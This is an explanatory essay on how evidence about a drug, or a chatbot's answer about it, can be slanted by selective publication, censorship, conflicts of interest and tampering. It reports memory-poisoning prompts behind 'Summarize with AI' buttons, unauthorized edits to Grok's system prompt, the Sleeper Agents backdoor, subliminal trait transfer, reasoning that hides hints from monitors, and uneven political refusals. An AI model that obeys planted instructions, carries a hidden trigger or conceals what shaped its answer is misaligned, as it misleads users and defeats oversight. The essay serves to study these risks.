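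Their paper describes a computer model in which simulated scientists compare a familiar treatment with a new one that is slightly better. Scientists who think the new treatment is promising test it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the same multiplication of odds as above. Policymakers run no tests and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends the policymakers studies by the scientists, but only those in which, by chance, the new treatment did badly. He doesn't invent results or run studies himself. In many runs of the model, the scientists concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became confident that it was worse.

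Small studies help the propagandist because they are more likely to give misleading results by chance. Suppose the patient's drug injures the liver in 2 of every 1,000 people, twice the limit for "safe". Ten university teams each give it to 500 people and publish whatever they find. Each team has about a 37% chance of seeing no injuries (0.998^500), so three or four of the ten will probably report a clean result. A sales representative can show the doctor those reports and leave out the rest. If the teams had together run one trial of 5,000 people, the chance of a clean result would have been about 1 in 22,000.

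The model's policymakers are more gullible than most real ones, since they give the propagandist's studies the same weight as any others. A doctor who knows who sent him a paper can discount it, and if he suspects there are other studies, he can search for them, since they are public. A chatbot may have no information about who promoted a study, because the representative's favourite papers reach it as ordinary search results or training text.

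### Refusals and incomplete answers

A chatbot can keep information back by refusing to answer or by leaving it out of the answer. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can ask elsewhere, but she may not notice the gap in a short or slanted answer.

Most studies measure refusals, because they are easier to count. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). In March 2026 it asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others.

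The models behind this average differed widely. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. Llama 4 Maverick refused none about the permissive places but 30% of those about the restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59% respectively. The researchers sent their questions in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. They could not establish the cause, which might be the training text, deliberate rules or caution about users' safety.

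Even a visible refusal can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against the Saudi crown prince on the ground that it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who made only the Saudi request would have wrongly believed that the model refused to criticise any political leader.

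The Oversight Board tested whether models would write criticism, not whether they left out facts. A model that declines to write a rude limerick about a king may still give an honest account of his reign. The researchers also counted a satirical poem with no criticism in it as a refusal, so the figures include some replies that users might not recognise as refusals.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) came closer to measuring omission. Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated most of them 100 times. Many of the questions concerned events that Chinese censors had removed from social media or people whose Wikipedia pages the government had blocked, so the researchers knew in advance what a full answer should contain.

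When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, and DeepSeek refused about 36%. No American model refused more than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models scored on this measure.

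Some of the inaccurate answers were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Other answers left out the main information needed to answer the question. One model's answer to a question about internet censorship was that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. It did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. A reader who had never heard of the Great Firewall would have no reason to think the answer incomplete.

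Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate only if it failed to convey the key facts. An answer that named a dissident and said he was arrested, but left out why, could go uncounted. Their figures therefore probably understate how much the models left out.

Chinese regulation may be the cause, but Pan and Xu say their study does not establish this. Since August 2023, China has required companies to keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused least, but it is only one model and has an academic background. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025, so the percentages describe models that people are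 unlikely to use today.

### Gaps in what a model has read

Regulators can order a company to restrict its model. Governments can also shape models they don't control by controlling what people write and publish. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), presents six studies as evidence for this.

They began with two collections of Chinese text that the state had scripted or selected: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 200,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched for long runs of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64% of the total but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned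 certain political leaders and institutions, as many as 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the matching documents.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorized text from state media. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The state media text was probably in their training data.

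In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested cause and effect using Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, and on general Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two collections had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes and added that power is concentrated in the central government. The answer from the copy with the most training on scripted news was that China is a democracy.

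In the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, and judged the one originally in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the originally Chinese answer about half the time, as they would have by guessing. When an AI model judged the answers, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. In the fifth study, the researchers found the same lean with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

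The sixth study looked beyond China, at 37 countries each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

Strong evidence shows that answers differ by language, but the evidence about why is weaker. People who write in Chinese may write more favorably about China than people who write in English, even without state influence. The Llama experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because scripted news had more effect than ordinary Chinese text. But nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiment on ChatGPT or Claude, and Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive.

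Their studies also measure how favourable an answer is, not what it leaves out. They could count scripted articles in CulturaX, but state control also removes text, and deleted posts about a protest leave nothing there to match. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have left little Chinese text about subjects such as collective protest. A model can't learn from text missing from its training data, so an honest developer with no wish to please Beijing may still produce a model with that gap.

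The commercial models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it appeared because it spent almost a year and a half in review, as the researchers explain at Good Authority. They therefore repeated the memory test and both language comparisons on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main results held, and every newer model still answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English.

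The newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases, but part of that increase may come from a change in the prompts. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page of the project's website, the researchers had to prompt the newer models differently because some of them commented on the phrase instead of continuing it. *Model Audit* repeats the language comparison and improves on it by using a panel of six models from several companies and countries to judge the answers. In the original paper, GPT-4o judged the answers of OpenAI's models, and Claude Opus judged those of Anthropic's.

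### How omissions come to light

Turner could count the missing trials because the FDA had a list of the trials that should exist. Pan and Xu could spot missing facts because they started from events they knew censors had removed. Reading the answer more carefully would not have helped in either case.

A trial register is a public list of clinical trials. Researchers register a trial before they recruit patients and state what they plan to measure, so readers can later notice if the trial, or one of its measurements, is never published. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance.

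Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials funded by the US heart institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Trial registration probably explains some of the drop, although treatments and research methods also changed over that period.

A trial register can show that a result is missing, but not what the result was. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials for which US law required sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 41% had results posted within the one-year deadline, and 64% had results posted at all. Still, the patient's doctor can look up her drug, count the completed trials and see how many have reported results. If he finds ten completed trials but only five papers, he knows not to rely on the odds of 10.5 to 1.

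Nothing similar exists for chatbots. Developers don't publish lists of what they removed from the training text, and no one could list what censorship prevented people from writing. The nearest substitute is to ask the same question in two languages, as Waight and colleagues did, and look for facts that appear in only one answer. A user who reads only one of the languages can do a rough check with a browser's translation tool.

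If the answers differ, she knows that at least one is incomplete or slanted, though not which. If they agree, she has learned less, because both could be slanted the same way. A company could translate every question into English behind the scenes, which would remove the difference between languages but not the influence of the training text. Some models already lean the same way in both languages. *Cross-Model Audit* compared nine current models within each language and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

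Asking a model from another country can reveal omissions that asking the same model in another language does not. In Pan and Xu's tests, the language of the question made much less difference than the country the model came from. A user who got a vague reply from DeepSeek about a jailed journalist would probably have got the facts from GPT-4o, even in Chinese. Switching models works best when the omission comes from pressure on the company, and less well when the information is missing from the training text, because developers in different countries collect much of the same web.

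The patient may find information with one regulator that another doesn't have. If a manufacturer files a trial in Europe but not in the United States, an American chatbot may overlook the European record. She can ask what warnings the drug carries in other countries. This question has a definite answer that she can look up.

### When silence counts as evidence

Sometimes the user knows that a source has the missing information. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that silence can then reveal that the information is unfavorable to the source.

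Suppose there are four equally common kinds of drug, which cause serious liver injury in 0, 1, 2 or 3 of every 1,000 patients. Each manufacturer knows its own rate and can prove it, and may keep quiet but not lie. If doctors hear nothing, they might begin by assuming the average, 1.5. The makers of drugs with rates of 0 and 1 will publish, because their rates are lower than that. Doctors can then work out that a silent company's drug has a rate of 2 or 3, an average of 2.5, so the makers of drugs with a rate of 2 will publish too. After that, doctors can conclude that a silent company's drug has a rate of 3.

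The argument fails if the source might not have the information. Suppose half of all manufacturers never measured the rate. The makers of the two worst drugs can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies that didn't measure it. Doctors who reason correctly will estimate a silent company's rate at about 1.8, which is lower than the two drugs' true rates of 2 and 3. A law that forces companies to run the test would restore Milgrom's result, even if they could still withhold the outcome.

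A legitimate reason for silence weakens the inference in the same way. By Milgrom's reasoning, Surgisphere's refusal to show reviewers its data suggested that it had something to hide, but agreements with clients could have kept an honest company from sharing its data too.

Milgrom's doctors also have to be suspicious enough, and real people often are not. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was high. The first players tended to hide low numbers, but the guessers did not lower their guesses enough when they were told nothing.

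The patient can use Milgrom's argument against the manufacturer. If the register shows that a trial of the drug's effect on the liver ended two years ago and the company has posted no results, she has some reason to suspect the results were poor. She can't do the same with the chatbot. If it mentions no liver trial, she doesn't know whether it found one and left it out, was told to ignore it, or never had access to one.

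## When the reasoner itself has been altered

If someone has altered the chatbot's system prompt, stored memory or weights, the patient can get a wrong answer even when the chatbot's search finds the public liver trial. Money is the most familiar cause of altered judgement in a doctor.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, a user asked Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most disinformation on X, the social network that Musk also owns. The user then demanded to see Grok's instructions. According to Al-Sibai's *Get Grokked*, the instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

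xAI confirmed that the line was real. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it once users had pointed it out, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI also maintained that users were free to read Grok's system prompt. But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) noted that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin explained this as a precaution against the text slipping into answers by accident.

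The line didn't change the web pages themselves, so Grok could have cited real pages accurately while omitting the most relevant ones. A user who hadn't demanded the instructions would probably have taken such an answer for an assessment of all the evidence. Asking for the instructions is an uncertain check, because a model can refuse or make some up. In this case, xAI confirmed that the line was real.

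The second change was much easier to notice. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people on X about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Users spotted this because the claims turned up in answers to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that it went on for several hours. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, made early that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

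The person who made the change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not name the person. It promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, people asking those questions would have had little reason to suspect it existed. Users found both changes, but in each case either the change was clumsy or someone asked an unusually pointed question. The two episodes are therefore poor evidence of how often companies or their employees alter a prompt without anyone noticing.

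An alteration can also be authorized. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that in July 2025 Grok's developer, xAI, told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and that users accused the chatbot of tilting right. Even a reader who knows the wording of that instruction has to decide whether it is sensible caution about the press or a way of discounting inconvenient reports.

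### Recommendations planted in memory

Unlike a system prompt, which affects everyone who uses the product, stored memory affects one user. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own chatbot with a request already typed in. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also tell the assistant to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source, or to recommend it first in future conversations. If the assistant complies, the instruction stays in its memory after the visitor closes the page.

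The researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were legitimate businesses, and several of the prompts promoted sites that give health or financial advice. One asked the assistant to remember a health service as a "source of expertise". Companies need little skill to do this because they can add such buttons with free software, which its makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

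Suppose the patient clicked one of these buttons last spring on a health site run by the drug's manufacturer. When she asks about her liver in the autumn, the assistant may treat that site as an authority and give less weight to an independent one. Both sites may be unchanged. She has no reason to connect the answer with a summary she read months ago.

Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported attacks against its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. The count of 50 prompts covers only links in email traffic, so it leaves out buttons that visitors found on websites.

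Changes to an assistant's memory are the easiest of these alterations for a user to check. Most assistants have a settings page that lists saved memories, where she can delete any she doesn't recognise. A clean list doesn't rule out tampering, since ChatGPT can also draw on past chats. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. That helps only if the explanation includes what produced the recommendation, and researchers have often studied whether such explanations do.

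### Backdoors

An attacker who alters a model's weights leaves nothing for the user to read. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger, but a backdoor can also produce a plausible wrong answer. A tampered chatbot could be accurate about every drug except one, or wrong about that drug only when the question contained a certain phrase.

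In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual safety training, which rewards good behaviour and penalises bad. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Training a model specifically on prompts that had drawn out the bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

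Ordinary testing does little to detect such a backdoor. If an inspector asks the patient's chatbot 10,000 medical questions and none contains the trigger, a model with the backdoor will pass as often as a clean one. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 1, and a million more questions without the trigger would add no evidence. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that an attacker can build some backdoors that no feasible test will find.

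### Traits that pass through meaningless data

A developer can read training data with perfect attention before using it and still fail to prevent all this, as Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. This copy had never seen the instruction about owls, but after training it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%.

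The researchers also used a teacher that earlier training had made hostile to people. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. When asked a set of harmless questions, the student still gave harmful or hostile answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. AI classifiers that examined the data could not reliably detect the trait.

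The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different original models. This suggests that the trait is carried by slight statistical patterns in the numbers that only a closely related model will pick up, and probably not by a coded message in the usual sense. Cloud and colleagues also proved a simplified version of the result. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever those outputs are about.

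Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, later repeated the experiment with open models and found that the trait transferred only under some conditions. LoRA is a method of further training that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of numbers added to them. The trait was weak or absent when this set was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1. They could not examine the commercial models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its training service works.

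The trait also depended on the system prompt. In one test, Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". With that prompt, up to 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. With no system prompt the figure was 13%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%, and with a prompt that called the model Qwen it was below 1%. The system prompt worked much like a backdoor's trigger, and someone who tested the student without it would have found almost no sign of the trait.

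These conditions make subliminal learning hard to use for a drug company that can only post pages on the web. The company would need a model closely related to the one it wanted to influence, and a developer willing to train on the related model's output in a suitable way. A supplier of training data or an employee of the developer would be better placed. None of these experiments planted a belief about a particular product, but they show that a person can read every line of a dataset, find nothing wrong and still be mistaken about what it will do to a model. To rule out this risk, a developer has to know which model produced the data as well as what the data contains.

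### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If that text recorded everything that influenced the model, anyone reading it would find the planted memory or the line in the system prompt. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether the reasoning is that complete. They asked two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably A or a piece of hidden-looking text that seemed to give the answer away. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

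Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers almost every time, but in most of the tests they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

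Newer results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had changed their answer, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its score in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. A second method of scoring the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%, so the measured rate depends partly on the scoring method.

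The rate of acknowledgment also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor's opinion. A planted "trusted source" would most resemble the second kind, an appeal to authority.

The patient usually reads only the answer, and her chatbot may not show the reasoning at all. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, referred to it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers.

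Suppose a model never mentions an influence that wasn't there. If it acknowledges 69.7% of real ones, then reasoning that mentions none favours an uninfluenced answer by a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.303, or about 3.3 to 1. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, the ratio is 1.3 to 1. An acknowledgement is far more informative than silence, so a patient who reads that the chatbot was told to prefer the manufacturer's website has learned something important.

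*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, with an added line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time, although they had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did in about half of the cases. A patient who read only an explanation that left out the hint would have thought that the medical facts had led to the answer. However, the hint was blunt, and the models might reasonably have treated it as a request to explain the answer supplied.

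The same team also deleted the details that the models' explanations had relied on, one at a time, from each question. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. Details whose removal didn't change the answer may still have played a part, since a diagnosis can rest on several signs and still hold when any one of them is missing.

In most of these tests the hint was part of the question, but planted memories reach a model by another route. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the route matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as her political leanings, either in her message or as identical text returned by a tool that had looked up her profile, notes or emails. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the text came from the tool. Telling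 the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in seven of them, but in four of those this was mainly because the models became less open about what was in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues then used another AI model as a monitor to judge from the transcripts whether an answer had followed the user's preference. When the preference had been delivered through a tool, showing the monitor the reasoning as well as the answer made no detectable difference, although it did help a weaker monitor. The experiments involved users' own preferences rather than a company's advertising. If the same is true of planted recommendations, asking an assistant to explain itself is least reliable in the situation where Microsoft suggests doing so.

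Reasoning can also go wrong when no one has tampered with the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length did this less often, but still did it. A patient can try a version of this test by asking whether drug A is safer for the liver than drug B, and then, in a new chat, whether B is safer than A. If the model answered yes both times, that would show that it made up at least one of the arguments to support its answer.

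*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) traces another kind of departure to safety training. In its tests, models sometimes departed from a source document they were supposed to follow. When Claude did this, it typically argued first in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, while GPT-4o usually discussed how the text was organised and did not mention the departure. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without knowing that its task was to follow the document could have taken the departure for responsible caution.

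Anthropic describes the stated reasoning of its latest model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a good reflection of what the model then does. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor.

### Payments and ghostwriters

A company can change what a doctor gains from a judgement, even though nobody can edit his instructions. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) compared records of drug companies' payments to American doctors with those doctors' prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Most of the payments were meals, which cost less than $20 on average. Compared with doctors who had accepted no such meals, those who had accepted a single meal promoting the blood-pressure drug nebivolol had 70% higher odds of prescribing it over similar drugs. For olmesartan, another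 blood-pressure drug, the odds were 52% higher.

Sales representatives may prefer to invite doctors who already like the drug, so the lunches may not have caused the whole difference. Doctors are also poor judges of whether they have been influenced. When Michael Steinman and colleagues (2001) surveyed trainee doctors, 61% said that gifts and contact with sales representatives did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors. The patient's doctor could sincerely deny that lunch influenced his "yes" and be wrong.

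Companies can also ghostwrite papers. The company or a firm it hires drafts the paper, and an academic who did little of the work appears as the author. Joseph Ross and colleagues (2008) found evidence of this in internal documents about Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the company withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The documents came to light only because patients had sued. They described manuscripts that Merck employees or medical writing firms had prepared before the company recruited outside academics, who were often listed as the first authors.

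A ghostwritten paper can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Readers are mistaken about who chose the evidence and the emphasis, and they may take the manufacturer's opinion for an independent one. Joseph Wislar and colleagues (2011) surveyed the people who signed 630 articles published in six leading medical journals in 2008. Respondents reported that about 8% of the articles had a ghost author, someone who qualified as an author but was not listed. The true share may well be higher, since respondents were reporting on papers they had signed themselves.

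Medical journals try to deal with these problems by requiring authors to declare payments, but authors do not always comply. Cole Wayant and colleagues (2018) compared disclosures in cancer drug trials with American payment records and found that about a third of authors had not fully disclosed what they had received from the trial's sponsor. Readers can find such omissions if they check public payment records, but only in countries that keep them.

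Even a complete declaration leaves the reader to work out how much to discount the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had volunteers guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the researchers disclosed this to the guessers, these advisers raised their suggestions further, from about $20 to about $24 on average. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and they guessed less accurately than those who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned.

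Doctors can err in the opposite direction. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The doctors trusted company-funded trials less, even when the trials were rigorous. Peer reviewers may not react to conflicts of interest at all. In an experiment at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) showed the authors' declarations of interest to some reviewers but not others, and the two groups rated the papers about equally.

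Disclosure probably does more good before the advice is given. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest turned it down more often if they would have to disclose it. Disclosure rules could therefore lead fewer doctors to take the money, though this does not help patients whose doctors already have.

Ross and his co-authors declared a conflict of interest of their own, since lawyers for people suing Merck had paid them as consultants. Merck disputed their conclusions. The declaration gave readers good reason to be cautious, but they had to check the company documents the article cited to judge whether it was right.

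## The argument that no one can ever be sure, premise by premise

A patient who has read about invented studies, hidden trials, altered prompts and paid doctors may decide that she can't believe anyone about her drug. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. You may rely on a judgement only if you have reason to think that no one tampered with it.
2. Every such reason reaches you through sources that someone could have tampered with too.
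3. No source can supply the reason for trusting itself.

So no one may rely on anyone.

To see how the conclusion follows, suppose she trusts her doctor because the hospital's website lists his qualifications. By premise 1, she needs a reason to trust the website. She finds one in the medical board's register, but then she needs a reason to trust the register. Because her sources are finite, the chain must either end at a source she trusts for no reason, which violates premise 1, or return to a source she has already used, which violates premise 3 because that source becomes part of the evidence for itself.

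The strength of the argument depends on what "reason" means. If it means proof, the conclusion is only that nobody has proof, which is true, but we can still act on good evidence. If it means evidence, premise 2 matters less than it seems to, because a source that someone could have corrupted can still provide evidence. The argument is alarming only if we ask for evidence rather than proof in premise 1 and then, in premise 2, assume that any possibility of tampering makes the evidence worthless.

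### Whether she needs a reason at all

Reductionists accept something close to premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, reasons that don't ultimately rest on testimony, and must have no good reason to think the statement false. They are called reductionists because they claim that learning from other people reduces to perception, memory and inference. The encyclopedia traces the view to David Hume and lists Elizabeth Fricker among its modern defenders.

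Hume was not sceptical about testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes him as saying of reasoning from testimony that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful, and even necessary". Some reductionists think we may trust what people tell us because experience shows that such reports are usually true. C. A. J. Coady objected that no one has checked nearly enough reports to establish this, since anyone who tried would soon have to rely on other people's word about medicine or history. Fricker's version of reductionism avoids this problem by requiring only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion.

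The patient may have some reason to trust her doctor that doesn't depend on anyone who could have deceived her. The doctor once told her that a sprained ankle would heal in six weeks, and she felt it heal in that time. A reductionist can therefore accept premise 1 but reject premise 2, and so avoid the conclusion. But a correct prediction about an ankle is weak evidence that the doctor is right about a liver, and even weaker evidence about whether someone has paid the doctor to recommend this pill. Fricker thinks a layperson must accept an expert's judgement over her own if she has good ground to trust the expert's sincerity, and such a payment would undermine that ground.

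Reductionism also seems too demanding. A three-year-old has no record of how often her parents have been right, yet she surely learns from them. A visitor to an unfamiliar city can believe a passer-by who says the hotel is three blocks away, although he knows nothing about her.

Non-reductionists such as Thomas Reid, Coady and Tyler Burge reject premise 1 for this sort of reason. They think a hearer is entitled to believe what she is told unless she has a good reason not to. Reid compared testimony to sight, which we trust without first proving that our eyes work. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe one another, and have some sense of when not to believe. Burge thinks this entitlement doesn't depend on experience of how often people are right.

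Critics reply that this permits gullibility. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which says that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against the report but would be foolish to believe it. Someone reading a health page with no named author is in a similar position, because she doesn't know who wrote it or why.

John Hardwig went further and called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, but insisted that she can gain knowledge from it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, thinks calling it blind concedes too much, because it seems to imply that her trust is never rationally justified. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes Hardwig as holding that people who trust the right experts gain knowledge but are lucky to have trusted well.

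Reliabilism, which Goldman helped to found, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can show that it did. Someone could therefore know something without being able to give a reason for it. If that is right, Premise 1 sets the wrong requirement. A patient's belief can be justified if her doctor is in fact reliable, even if she has never investigated him. This may answer the philosophical question of whether she has knowledge, but it doesn't help her decide whether to take the pill, because she can't tell whether her doctor is reliable.

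Tampering with other doctors can also keep a patient from knowing that a drug is safe, even when her own doctor is honest. Many philosophers think a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose half the doctors in town had taken money to call the drug safe. A patient who happened to see an honest doctor would hear the truth, but she could easily have seen one who had been paid. Guerrero uses this condition in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* to argue that a bare statement by an expert with interests of his own does not pass on knowledge, even if the expert has it.

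### How common tampering must be to cancel the default

Non-reductionists allow that a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, can cancel the default. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He is justified in believing the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. If the patient found a payment from the manufacturer in her doctor's records, that discovery would also weaken her justification, but less than the blindfold weakens Goldman's, because a paid doctor may still look at the evidence.

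News about other sources is harder to apply. *New sources of inaccuracy* reports that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Nobody had tampered with anything. The episode is a good reason to doubt that system's ability to recognise a joke, but a much weaker reason to doubt what another company's chatbot has found in a drug's leaflet. Likewise, the change to Grok's instructions about Elon Musk is more relevant to its answers about Musk than to its answers about the liver.

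How much a general warning about corrupt answers matters depends on how many answers are corrupt. In an invented example, a patient asks whether her drug is safe. An honest source calls 95% of safe drugs and 5% of unsafe drugs safe, while a corrupted source calls every drug safe. Before asking, she thinks there is a 67% chance that her drug is safe, or odds of 2 to 1.

| Share of sources corrupted | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Probability that the drug is safe after a "yes" |
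|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 97.4% |
| 2% | 13.8 | 96.5% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 92.9% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 78.8% |

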